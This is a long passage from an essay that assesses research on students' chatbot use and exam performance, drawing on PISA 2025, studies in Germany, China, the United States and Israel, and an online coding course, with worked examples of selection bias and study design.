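The most widely reported comparison of this kind comes from PISA, in which the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tests 15-year-olds every few years. In 2025, more than 760,000 students from 91 countries and economies took part. They also reported how often they used any AI chatbot for four purposes: summarizing a text, researching a new topic, drafting writing assignments, and "to help me learn". According to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, 29 percent of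 students across OECD countries used AI to draft assignments at least once a week, and 46 percent used it that often to help them learn. Fourteen percent never or almost never used it for any of the four purposes.

The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never drafted assignments with AI scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost every day. In *PISA 2025* (2026), Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning. On that scale, the 28-point gap equals about 1.4 years.

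The full results are in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, with the analysis of AI in chapter 4, *Student school life and beyond*. The OECD adjusted these scores only for students' socio-economic status, so the 28-point gap in effect compares students from similar families. The adjustment probably widened the gap, because frequent users tended to come from richer families and non-users from poorer ones, and richer students usually score higher.

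PISA tests each student only once, so the OECD had no earlier scores to adjust for and can't tell whether the daily users were behind before they had ChatGPT. They may well have been, because a 15-year-old who finds reading and writing hard has more reason than her classmates to have a chatbot summarize the reading and draft the essay. The OECD also analyzed each purpose for using AI separately. A student who drafts with AI every day probably uses it for other things too, so even if AI caused the whole gap, drafting might not be the cause.

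The pattern of scores also points to selection. For both summarizing and research, students who used AI only once or twice a year scored lower than those who never used it and those who used it between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use can hardly have lowered their science scores, so these students must have differed from the others in some other way, perhaps including how carefully they filled in the questionnaire.

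The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused all of it. ChatGPT had existed for about three years at most when students took the test. If it caused the whole gap, using it daily to draft writing assignments would have reduced students' science learning over that time by nearly half.

Schleicher reports that students who believe intelligence can grow scored 28 points higher in science than those who don't, after adjustment for socio-economic status. He warns that doing well may create this belief, since students whose efforts succeed have reason to think that ability can improve. The same caution applies to comparing AI users with non-users, because failure may lead students to use AI.

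Differences between students who use AI and those who don't can bias the comparison in either direction. Students who used AI almost every day also reported more curiosity, which one would expect to raise their scores. The true effect could be a loss smaller or larger than 28 points, or a gain.

The OECD cautions that the results may reflect "who adopts AI and how they use it." Hong's Fortune article, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (2026), quotes that caution but also says PISA found that AI "has led to" lower scores. An OECD video page, *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), has better wording. It says higher-performing students tend to be those who don't use AI, without making any claim about AI's effect on them.

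Favorable results from PISA need the same care. The Star reports that daily users scored 13 points higher if their teachers regularly had them assess AI-generated information, but richer students were more likely to get such lessons. Among all students, the OECD found no average link between these lessons and science scores after accounting for student and school backgrounds.

Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because countries differ in too many other ways for us to learn much about chatbots from their scores. Almost 40 percent of Japanese students said they didn't use AI for schoolwork, compared with 4 percent in Vietnam, and Japan scored 81 points higher in science. But Singapore, which promotes AI tools in its schools, scored higher than Japan.

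### What earlier grades can fix

In the first invented course, a researcher who knew which students were strong could compare strong users with strong non-users (82 and 80) and weak users with weak non-users (62 and 60). Both comparisons would show the correct gain of 2 points. Researchers try to do this when they adjust for earlier grades.

It works only as well as the grades measure what matters. Suppose that earlier grades put one student in five in the wrong group, so that of the 100 students who look strong, 20 are really weak. If students use ChatGPT as before, the averages among those who look strong are:

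- users (16 strong, 16 weak): 72
- non-users (64 strong, 4 weak): 78.8

The gap is −6.8 points, and it is the same among students whose grades look weak. Adjusting for grades that classify students correctly four times out of five moves the estimate from −10 to −6.8, but the true effect is +2.

A German study had much better information about its students than the OECD did. In *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024), Wecks, Voshaar and colleagues followed 193 students in an introductory accounting course in the winter of 2023–24. The students wrote an essay on a case study during the semester. After the final exam, the researchers ran the essays through ZeroGPT, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and classified 59 students as AI users. They couldn't tell which chatbot or model the students had used.

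The users scored 9.0 points lower than the non-users on the 100-point exam. Wecks and colleagues then adjusted for school-leaving grades, tutorial attendance, earlier attempts at the exam and several other characteristics, which reduced the gap to 6.7 points. That is still a large gap in a course where the average score was 45 and the pass mark was 41. But adjusting for these rough measures removed a quarter of the original gap, and better measures might have removed more.

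Wecks and colleagues conclude that they measured an effect of AI use and not just an association. They point out that students wrote the essays before the exam, so low exam scores can't have caused them to use AI. But a student often knows weeks before the exam that she is failing, and that could lead her to use AI. They also cite the RESET test, a statistical check, as a sign that they left out no important variable. The test detects curved relationships that a straight-line model would miss, but it generally can't detect an unmeasured trait, such as how much a student cares about accounting.

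Adjusting for some differences between users and non-users can hide part of ChatGPT's effect. If having ChatGPT led students to skip tutorials, any learning they lost by skipping is part of that effect, and comparing students with equal attendance leaves that loss out. Ideally, researchers adjust only for what they measured before students began using the chatbot.

The gap was nearly twice as large among students with good school grades, while those with weaker grades showed no clear loss. Wecks and colleagues argue that good students lose more because they would have learned more by writing the essay themselves. The result makes it unlikely that poor school grades explain the whole gap. Low motivation still could, since a bright student who doesn't care about the course may both have ChatGPT write her essay and study too little for the exam.

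### A student who turns to ChatGPT because the course is going badly

Even a perfect measure of students' past ability would miss difficulties that start later. Chen, Judicke and colleagues show why this matters in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (October 2026), which includes both a random comparison and one based on students' own choices. They studied 153 students in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The students had a GPT-4o chatbot set up as a tutor that withheld answers, though they could often get more than hints by pressing it. They also had a feedback tool that commented on a proof only after they had submitted an attempt.

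The researchers first assigned access at random, giving both tools to half of the students after the first midterm exam and to the rest after the second. Students with early access scored 2.6 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, they scored 2.5 points lower, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

After that exam, everyone could use both tools freely. Students scored an average of 3.0 points lower on the third midterm for every 100 messages they sent to the chatbot, after adjustment for their second midterm score, use of the feedback tool, and confidence at the start of the study. Less confident students used the chatbot more. Among students with the same exam score, those who were one point more confident on a seven-point scale sent 39 percent fewer messages.

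Chen and colleagues think students probably had the chatbot supply steps they needed to work out themselves, and they recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. They also acknowledge that unmeasured differences between students may partly explain the result.

Suppose two students, Ana and Ben, both scored 75 on the second midterm and started out equally confident. Ben understands the next unit easily, sends the chatbot 20 messages and scores 80 on the third midterm. Ana struggles from the first lecture and would score 65 without the chatbot. She sends it 220 messages and scores 70, so it has raised her score by 5 points. But an analysis that treats the two as equal because their earlier scores and confidence matched would link Ana's 200 extra messages to a score 10 points lower, or 5 points per 100 messages.

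Adjusting for the second midterm or the confidence survey can't fix this, because both came before Ana's trouble began.

The results for the feedback tool offer some support for Chen and colleagues' explanation. Less confident students also used this tool more, but its heavy users didn't score lower. If heavy chatbot users scored lower only because struggling students use every tool more, heavy users of the feedback tool should have scored lower too. But the feedback tool required a written attempt, so students who couldn't begin a proof could only ask the chatbot. Heavy chatbot use may therefore be a sign that a student was struggling more. Chen and colleagues warn that their estimates don't show that the two tools have different effects.

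### Finding out who used what

Researchers also have to know which students used a chatbot and what they used it for. The simplest method is to ask students, but they forget or prefer not to say. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes could compare what students reported a week later with the records of the ChatGPT accounts the students had been given.

| Use of AI, among students with access | Students' own reports | Account logs |
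|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46 percent | 56 percent |
| Drafting text | 17 percent | 29 percent |
| Editing text | 14 percent | 23 percent |

A language model sorted the logged messages and may have made mistakes. Still, students seem to have underreported drafting the most relative to how often it happened. Assuming everyone who reported having ChatGPT draft text had done so, about two in five of the students who did it didn't report it, even though they had permission to use AI and no obvious reason to hide it. A survey that compares students who delegate work to ChatGPT with those who ask it for explanations would put many of these students in the wrong group.

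If such errors are random, they make the chatbot's effect look smaller. Suppose that using it lowers students' scores by 10 points and that a quarter of each group is mislabeled. Then 75 percent of the supposed users really used it, as did 25 percent of the supposed non-users. Even if the groups are otherwise alike, their average scores differ by only (0.75 − 0.25) × 10 = 5 points.

Errors that depend on ability are worse, because they can create a gap between users and non-users even where ChatGPT has no effect. AI detectors flag predictable writing, so if weak students write more predictably, a detector will flag more of them, whether or not they used a chatbot. In the German accounting course, the share of students classified as users ranged from 20 to 41 percent, depending on the cutoff used with ZeroGPT. These students did worse at every cutoff, and also when the researchers tried a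 detector designed for German. The result is therefore less dependent on one program, but both detectors could have the same bias.

Wecks and colleagues also surveyed the students anonymously. Of the 30 who answered, 30 percent said they had used AI for the essay, almost the same as the 31 percent ZeroGPT flagged. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. Even if the totals matched exactly, the detector could have flagged the wrong students.

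Logs are more reliable, but they usually cover only one tool. In the proof course, 46 of 152 students never sent the course chatbot a message. Some of them may have regularly used ordinary ChatGPT for homework, which the rules allowed and the researchers didn't record.

The randomized half of that study has the same gap in its records. Students who had to wait for the course tools could use other chatbots in the meantime, so the comparison measures what the tools added to whatever students already had. Suppose that 80 percent of students with access to a chatbot use one, but so do 60 percent of those without. If using one lowers a student's score by 5 points, the two groups' average scores will differ by only 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. Proctors at Middlebury kept AI use in the comparison group close to zero, but proctors can't supervise students at home for a whole semester.

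### What better designs assume

Assigning access at random removes selection because students don't choose their group. But selection returns if researchers compare only the *adopters*, the students who took up the offer, with the whole comparison group. Suppose the researchers in the first invented course offer ChatGPT to 50 strong and 50 weak students chosen at random, and 10 of the strong students and 40 of the weak ones use it. No one else uses it.

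- adopters: (10 × 82 + 40 × 62) ÷ 50 = 66
- everyone offered ChatGPT: (10 × 82 + 40 × 80 + 40 × 62 + 10 × 60) ÷ 100 = 71
- comparison group: 70

The adopters score 4 points below the comparison group even though ChatGPT helped them. Comparing everyone who was offered ChatGPT with everyone who wasn't gives the correct effect of access, a gain of 1 point. Half of the students offered ChatGPT used it, so the effect on users is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 points. A large experiment in an online coding course reported better exam scores among adopters, but how much weight that result deserves depends on how the researchers accounted for differences between adopters and other students.

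A random comparison still relies on some assumptions. Random assignment has to produce similar groups, which is more likely with 1,000 students than with 30. The groups also have to remain similar until the final test. At Middlebury, 97 percent of students came back for the second session, so dropouts could hardly have distorted the result. Finally, students with ChatGPT must not pass the benefit on to the comparison group. If a student with ChatGPT explains a proof to her roommate in the comparison group, both learn, and the measured effect shrinks. The researchers in Turkey reduced this risk by assigning whole classes rather than individual students.

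When researchers can't keep a chatbot from anyone, they can use an *encouragement design*. They invite a random half of the students to use it, perhaps with reminders or a free subscription, and compare everyone invited with everyone else. Suppose that the invitation raises use from 50 to 70 percent and the average score by 1 point. The estimated effect on the students it persuaded is:

1 ÷ (0.70 − 0.50) = 5 points

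This method assumes that the invitation changed scores only by changing who used the chatbot. If the invitation came with a workshop on study habits, and the workshop alone added half a point, the true effect of the chatbot would be 2.5 points instead of 5. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such error, and the margin of error, by five. The method also assumes that the invitation didn't discourage anyone from using the chatbot. The result applies only to students who used the chatbot because they were invited. Those who would have used it anyway might gain more or less.

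*Difference-in-differences* needs no random assignment. It compares the change in users' scores with the change in non-users' scores over the same period. If users go from 70 to 68 while non-users go from 75 to 77, the estimated effect is:

(68 − 70) − (77 − 75) = −4 points

The method removes any difference between the groups that stays the same, such as the users' starting 5 points lower. It assumes that the users would also have gained 2 points without the chatbot. Researchers can check whether the two groups' results changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but this can't prove that they would have continued to. Ana would break the assumption, because she began using the chatbot heavily just as her results started to fall.

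Wecks and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with 27 students who had failed the accounting exam a year earlier, before ChatGPT was in wide use. On the next attempt, the 15 they classified as AI users scored about the same as the 12 others. The users had done much better the first time, so they had improved less, and the researchers concluded that AI had held them back. But the non-users would probably have improved more in any case, because very low scores are partly due to bad luck and the students who get them usually improve the most.

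### Questions to ask of a headline

These questions apply to any report that students who use ChatGPT score higher or lower than others:

- Who decided which students used it? If the students did, the gap includes selection, however many of them took part.
- What did the researchers know about the students beforehand? Family background is a poor substitute for an earlier score, and an earlier score misses trouble that began later.
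- How did they find out who used it? Surveys miss users, detectors may flag the wrong students, and logs may cover only one chatbot.
- What did the comparison group use? If many of them also had ChatGPT, a small difference between the groups could hide a large effect.
- Did the researchers compare everyone who was offered the chatbot, or only those who took it up?
- Could the chatbot plausibly have caused a difference of that size and pattern? If students who use it twice a year seem to lose as much as those who use it every week, something else is probably responsible.
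- Did students take the test without the chatbot?

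## Whether the losses appear over months of ordinary schooling

Most of the experiments described so far fixed which chatbot students used and how long they worked. In ordinary schooling, students choose both. People who think that open access lowers exam performance expect students to finish early, so that small losses build up over a year. But a year also gives students time to notice a bad exam mark and change how they work.

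The main evidence on longer periods comes from school and university records of students who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. The selection problems described in the last section therefore apply to all of it, though some of these studies handle them much better than PISA could.

### A Chinese county over 30 months

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Riley bases most of his case on this study. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of marks from monthly closed-book exams in seven or nine subjects. It also supplied weekly homework marks and the times at which students opened and submitted each assignment online.

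In late June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI, after teachers had told them to look up the registration dates in their apps. About 80 percent had started by then, compared with almost none in 2022. They mostly used Doubao, DeepSeek and other ordinary Chinese chatbots, because ChatGPT isn't available in mainland China without a VPN.

The study uses difference-in-differences, with the month before each student started using AI as the baseline and students who never started as the comparison group. All scores are scaled so that 100 is the average for students who hadn't yet used AI.

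Six to ten months after students started using a chatbot, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower. The time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. The exam loss was small in the first month, grew for about half a year and then leveled off. Strömberg and colleagues think it took time to appear because students had to learn how to get their homework done with a general chatbot, whereas the students in Turkey had one already set up for their exercises.

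The cut in homework time doesn't explain a loss of this size. The Chinese students spent 30 percent less time on homework, close to the 28 percent that ChatGPT users at Middlebury could have saved while still matching the comparison group. They spent 35 hours a week in class and only seven to nine on their main homework, so the time they saved was 5 or 6 percent of their total study time. A loss of 20 percent is about what one would expect if homework had stopped teaching them anything and an hour of it had previously taught them as much as an hour in class.

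Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework matters more than the hours spent on it would indicate, because it makes students practice. They also suspect that students who hand their weekend homework over to AI do so with smaller tasks during the week, and then learn less from each lesson because they haven't practiced the previous one. These guesses are reasonable, but they can't be tested with the study's data.

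### Who carried the loss

The researchers couldn't see what students typed, so they took fast work as a sign that students had delegated it to AI. Students who didn't use AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81 percent took less than 50 minutes, got very high homework marks and did badly in exams. If the other 19 percent lost nothing, the group's average loss of about 20 percent means these fast workers lost about 25 percent.

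Exam scores probably fell a little too among AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes on an assignment. These users did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI didn't make their study time less productive. But the average non-user took 64 minutes, and non-users who took longer scored higher, so the non-users in this comparison scored somewhat below average. The AI users had been about average before they started using AI.

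The researchers say that the link between homework time and exam scores isn't causal, so making the fast workers spend an hour on homework wouldn't necessarily restore their scores.

*The 50 Percent Problem*, another version of Riley's essay, reports that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. The paper's figure is half of *AI users* with more than five months' experience, and it counts them as fully outsourcing if they took under 45 minutes. Many users had only just started, but even if all of them had reached that stage, they made up 80 percent of students, so the share would be 40 percent of all students.

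Exam scores fell by 27 percent on average in the social sciences, with politics and geography among the worst affected. They fell by about 22 percent in mathematics and science, 17 percent in English and 9 percent in Chinese. It is surprising that geography suffered more than mathematics, because the short experiments in Turkey and at Middlebury suggested that chatbots might harm problem-solving but help students learn facts and concepts. Perhaps students have the chatbot fill in a geography worksheet at home, but ask it questions when they are given half an hour to learn about carbon capture.

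Students had a warning in each monthly closed-book exam, and there is some sign that they or their teachers adapted. The loss after five months of use fell from around 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent by June 2025. It shrank in much the same way among students who had started in October 2022, so the change doesn't come only from different students taking up AI. A loss of 16 percent is still large, but Strömberg and colleagues point out that a teacher usually sees only one subject, where even students without AI have a fall this large in about 4 percent of cases. The decline across the county was also slow at first. They estimate that AI lowered the average exam score of all students by only 3.4 percent over the first two school years, and by 9.9 percent by June 2025.

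### The entrance exams

The most alarming figures in the study come from China's two entrance exams, the Zhongkao for high school and the Gaokao for college. The losses often given in news reports, 24 and 18 percent, apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more. Across everyone who had started using AI by June 2025, the estimated loss was 7 percent on each exam. *The 50 Percent Problem* at one point presents the larger figures as falls in "overall student performance," although it describes them correctly later.

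The loss might grow more slowly on the entrance exams than on monthly exams, which test what the class has just covered. The entrance exams cover several years of work, so a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. If that is right, later cohorts will lose more than 7 percent, because many of the users in 2025 had only recently started.

But the evidence for the entrance exams is weaker. Each student takes such an exam only once or twice, so researchers can't check whether the scores of future users and non-users followed the same trend before AI use, a check they did make for the monthly exams. For the "before" score, they used each student's last monthly exam before starting AI, which is a quite different test. A separate analysis that adjusts for family background and compares students within the same class found a smaller loss on the Gaokao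 for the two-year users, 14 percent instead of 18.

Earlier exam scores do support the result. The students who took the Gaokao in 2025 had taken the Zhongkao in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and those who later used AI had scored within about 0.1 points of those who never did. Users and non-users as a whole were therefore similar to begin with. This is weaker evidence about the two-year users, who were among the first to start and may have differed from those who started later.

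### How large is a loss of 20 percent?

Strömberg and colleagues call their result similar to the 17 percent loss in Turkey. The percentages are similar, but a percentage of the average depends on how hard the exam was. If a teacher adds an easy section on which everyone gets 50 points, the average rises and the same loss becomes a smaller percentage, even though students have learned the same amount. The Turkish exam was very hard, with an average of 32 out of 100 in the textbook classes, and scores were widely spread. The two losses are less similar when each is compared with the spread of scores.

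| Exam | Loss as share of average | SD as share of average | Loss in SD | A middle student would fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | 17 percent | about 90 percent | 0.19 | 42nd percentile |
| Mathematics, China | 22 percent | 26 percent | 0.84 | 20th percentile |
| Average of all subjects, China | 20 percent | 15 percent | 1.4 | 8th percentile |

In mathematics, the only subject in both studies, the Chinese loss is more than four times the Turkish one. Months of use could well cause a larger loss than single sessions, but few things in education have effects of this size. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls 1.4 SD "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

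The figure of 1.4 SD is higher than the one for mathematics partly because averages over many subjects vary less than marks in one. A student who is weak in physics may be strong in English, and the two partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how closely marks in different subjects are related. If k subjects have the same spread and an average correlation of r, then:

(SD of the average ÷ SD of one subject)² = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

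In the Chinese data, averaging students' marks across eight subjects roughly halves the SD. That requires a correlation between subjects of only about 0.14, so a student's mark in one subject barely predicted her marks in the others. In most schools the correlation is much stronger. Variation in the difficulty of the monthly exams could explain some of this, since a hard physics paper in March spreads out physics scores without affecting English. Still, the low correlation is odd enough that other researchers should examine the data before anyone bases policy on the 1.4 figure.

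### Objections and replies

Demombynes suggests that something else may have both lowered students' scores and led them to use AI. In parts of China, many parents leave to work in distant cities, and their children's results tend to drop sharply. A girl whose mother leaves in October may get less help with her homework, turn to a chatbot and do worse in her exams. In the study, her lower scores would look like an effect of the chatbot.

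Strömberg and colleagues reply that if such shocks were common and severe enough to explain the whole loss, they would also show up among students who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when that was nearly everyone. They found only five non-users whose average fell by more than 20 percent in about six months. This is a good reply, but smaller shocks could still explain part of the loss, and Demombynes concludes that the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

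Students who had never used AI may also be a poor comparison group. They were unusual by June 2025, and some may have had strict parents who also made them study. But before anyone started using AI, the two groups' exam scores were within about 0.2 percent of each other and moved in parallel. The groups also had similar backgrounds. Fifty-one percent of users were boys, against 47 percent of non-users, and 16 percent had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, against 12.5 percent. The estimate stays at 20 percent when the comparison group also includes students who started using AI later, who were presumably less unusual.

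In the podcast *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, with Alyssa Van Camp, Henkel (2026) adds that the study measures homework time only through the online platform and gives little information about the quality of the exams. The first limitation mainly affects the estimate of how many students delegated. On exam quality, some exams used the same paper in every school in the county, so teachers couldn't make them easier or harder for their own classes. The loss on those exams was 23 percent.

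Henkel also notes that students reported their own AI use, and this is the most serious problem. Strömberg and colleagues argue that errors in the reported start dates would show in the scores. If students had started earlier than they said, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported date, but they didn't. If they had started later, the loss would take longer to appear but would end up just as large.

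This assumes that students' mistakes about when they started using AI were unrelated to their marks. A student who can't remember when she started may infer the date from when her schoolwork changed. Her reported start would then coincide with the start of the decline, even if one didn't cause the other. Students could avoid this error by checking their registration date, but the researchers don't know how many did.

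Some of the earliest dates are also hard to believe. The loss of around 25 percent in early 2023 is for students who said they had started five months before, in September 2022 or soon after, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that November. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the survey, didn't appear until August 2023. Other text generators existed, but it is hard to see how they could have done a Chinese teenager's homework in most subjects. If these students began months later than they remembered, their scores should have held steady for the first few months after the reported date. Instead, they had the largest five-month losses in the study.

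The same doubt applies to the entrance-exam losses of 18 and 24 percent, because anyone with two years of use by June 2025 must have started before Doubao existed. It matters much less for students who started in late 2024 or 2025, when good Chinese chatbots were free and adoption was rising fast. Their losses after five months were closer to 16 percent, which is probably the better figure to take from the study, at least until researchers can use chatbot companies' records instead of students' memories.

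### Ten years of mathematics problems

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), the American study of word problems and graphing problems mentioned in the first section, used records from ALEKS rather than surveying students. ALEKS is an online mathematics program with more than four million students a year. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but she has to solve a graphing problem by moving points and lines on the screen. If chatbots changed how students work, the records for the two kinds of problem should have begun to diverge after ChatGPT's release.

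A study of 3.2 million attempts at practice problems from 2015 to 2025 found that the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graphing problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 31 percent for high school students and 9 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth graders. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so larger falls among them are what one would expect if chatbots were responsible.

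Some students take the program's college placement test under supervision, and others take it at home. In about 12 million answers, students at home began answering word problems faster after ChatGPT's release, while supervised students didn't. If students had become faster at reading word problems, both groups would have sped up.

To find out what students had learned, Rismanchian and colleagues used a much smaller set of answers, those to the one question in 30 that the placement test chooses at random. The test picks the other questions according to how the student is doing, which makes scores hard to compare over time. The odds that a supervised student answered a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graphing problems, while for students at home they rose by 85 percent.

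Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25 percent fall isn't a fall of 25 points. Suppose that 60 in 100 students would have answered correctly, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5:

- supervised: 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, or about 53 in 100
- at home: 1.5 × 1.85 = 2.775, or about 74 in 100

The supervised result rests on 6,698 answers, about 300 per quarter, and is imprecise. In the same example, the number of students answering correctly could be anywhere from 46 to just under 60. A standard formula converts the change in odds into SDs, so that it can be compared with the school studies:

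ln(0.75) × √3 ÷ π ≈ −0.16 SD

The American figure of 0.16 SD is close to the Turkish loss and about a fifth of the Chinese loss in mathematics, which was 0.84 SD. The comparison is rough because the American figure averages over all students, including those who never used a chatbot, which makes it smaller than the effect on users. It would also miss any harm to graphing skills, because it uses graphing as the point of comparison. Even so, these differences can't easily explain the gap between the American and Chinese figures. If four in five students used chatbots for their practice, the effect on users would be 0.16 ÷ 0.8, or 0.2 SD.

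Rismanchian and colleagues didn't observe anyone using AI. They argue that AI use is the only explanation they can think of for scores falling under supervision and rising at home. But the two results could have separate causes. Students at home may have used a chatbot during the test, which would raise their scores regardless of what they had learned. Supervised students might have done worse on word problems because they read less well than earlier students, perhaps after missing school in the pandemic. Scores on the two kinds of problem moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, which counts against the reading explanation, but the placement data begin only in mid-2020 and have few answers per quarter.

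The practice data and the test data also come from different groups of students, so the study can't show that those who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. Their strongest finding is that students at home changed how they worked, and the loss of learning fits that finding well but is much less certain.

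### University grades

If chatbots let students hand in better work without learning more, grades should have risen more in courses that rely on homework and essays than in courses that rely on supervised exams. Two studies have looked for this pattern, though higher grades wouldn't show that students had learned more.

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, examined about 37,000 students at an Israeli university from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses where at least 40 percent of the grade came from work that AI could help with, compared with courses where at most 10 percent did. The chance of failing fell by about 30 percent.

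Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, did something similar with records from a large American university from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to read thousands of syllabi and find out how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work in 2019. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because most courses moved to unsupervised work in 2020 and were still moving back when ChatGPT arrived, so the researchers made two estimates. If the pandemic's effects on grades had ended by 2023, ChatGPT raised grades in fully unsupervised courses by 0.01 on a four-point scale, which could easily be chance. If those effects persisted, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.07. The researchers can rule out a rise of more than about 0.11, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

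Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also question the Israeli result, because a course could switch between the two groups from one year to the next and because the gain was no longer clearly different from zero in the strictest comparisons. They describe a third study, by Igor Chirikov, of a public university in Texas, where the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points in courses built entirely on writing and coding. They think the change in average grades was mostly similar in size across the three studies, and that the disagreement is over whether it is large enough to matter.

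The second-year grades in the Israeli study are more useful for judging learning. Hausman and colleagues compared students who took their introductory courses with AI available to students who had entered before ChatGPT's release. In second-year courses where AI could help, the students with AI experience scored 0.9 points higher. In those graded mainly by exams and lab work, they scored 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2. The researchers present this as evidence that using AI undermines the knowledge students need when AI is unavailable, but the margin of error includes zero, so the difference could also be due to chance.

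The largest loss within that margin, 1.2 points, is about 1.4 percent of the average grade of 84 in exam-based courses, far less than the 20 percent in China. University students may use chatbots better than teenagers, or have more reason to study before an exam. But instructors could also have hidden a loss by setting easier exams or adjusting marks to keep the average steady, since they didn't have to keep the exams equally hard from year to year.

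The same problem limits what the American study can show about learning. If students had learned less everywhere, they should have done worse in courses with supervised exams, and the gap between those courses and the unsupervised ones would have widened. The gap barely widened, but this is evidence against a large loss only if instructors graded to a fixed standard.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues checked whether grades still reflect ability. Before the pandemic, a student whose SAT score was 100 points higher than a classmate's earned a grade about 0.21 points higher on average. That link didn't weaken more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in others. So, relative to other courses, grades in these courses still rank students by earlier performance about as well as before, but the ranking could stay the same even if the whole class knew less.

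### What study would settle it

The evidence from ordinary schooling suggests a loss for school students, but estimates of its size differ. An effect of 0.2 SD would be a reason to change how teachers set homework, while one of 0.84 SD would mean chatbots had done more damage than almost anything else to happen to schools in decades.

A randomized trial over a full school year could tell these possibilities apart. Since most students already use chatbots, researchers using an encouragement design would have to persuade some to stop. They could offer the families of randomly chosen students a free setting that blocks chatbots on school nights, and otherwise let everyone study as they like. They would need each student's scores from before the offer, records of use that cover every chatbot, and closed-book exams written and marked by people outside the school. Testing students after a month,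 a term and a year, with some questions on material from much earlier, would show whether the losses grow or students catch up.

Not every family would accept, and some students would get around the block. Suppose that the offer reduces the share of students who use a chatbot for homework from 80 to 60 percent. The difference in scores between the two groups would then be only a fifth of the effect on those who stopped. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, a simple experiment needs roughly this many students:

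students per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in SD)²

- effect of 0.84 SD on users: difference of 0.168, about 570 per group
- effect of 0.2 SD on users: difference of 0.04, about 10,000 per group

A few big schools would therefore be enough to detect a loss as large as the Chinese one. Confirming a loss like the Turkish one would take a whole school district, and even more students if the researchers assigned whole schools to each group so that classmates couldn't share answers. The setting must also block only the chatbot, because a student who loses her games too may study more for that reason alone.

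## Whether chatbot access raises or lowers engagement

How chatbots affect learning over a year depends partly on students' engagement, which researchers measure in different ways. Suppose Maya, the statistics student from the first section, starts using ChatGPT in October. She enjoys the course more and comes to every lecture. She still hands in every problem set, but spends two hours a week on them instead of five, and when she tries an old exam question without help, she gives up after a minute. A researcher would report that ChatGPT had raised her engagement if they measured attendance or enjoyment, lowered it if they measured study time or persistence, and left it unchanged if they counted problem sets.

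Studies conflict on whether chatbot access raises or lowers engagement. Students in one Chinese county spent 30 percent less time on each assignment after they began using chatbots, and students with a chatbot in an experiment by Franco and colleagues attempted fewer practice questions. But in a laboratory study by Lehmann and colleagues, students who could paste exercises into ChatGPT completed more of them, partly because ChatGPT solved exercises for them.

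### A coding course that offered GPT-4

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a large randomized experiment on course participation. The experiment ran in spring 2023 in Code in Place, a free online programming course with students in 146 countries. The researchers randomly chose 3,581 of the 5,831 students who were still active after the first week. In the fourth week, these students got an email and a new button on the course page that opened a GPT-4 chat window. It looked like ChatGPT but had instructions not to solve the homework, although the researchers did little to test whether students could get around them. The other 2,250 students got neither the email nor the button.

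Nine days later, everyone could take an optional four-hour exam. Of the students offered GPT-4, 44.1 percent took it, compared with 48.4 percent of the others, a difference of 4.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The students offered GPT-4 were also 4.6 points less likely to complete the homework in week 6, though the two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer. Their attendance at the weekly class meetings was about 3 points lower, but the researchers made enough comparisons that this difference could be due to chance. The results surprised the researchers because other new features they had advertised in the same way had raised participation.

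Only 14.2 percent of the students offered GPT-4 used it before the exam, so using it can hardly explain the whole fall. If the offer had changed nothing for the other 86 percent, it must have cut participation among users by:

4.3 ÷ 0.142 ≈ 30 points

Sixty-two percent of the users took the exam. If GPT-4 had put off only users, about 92 percent of them would have taken the exam without it, even though it was optional and fewer than half of their classmates took it. It is more likely that the email or the button put off some students who never opened the chat window.

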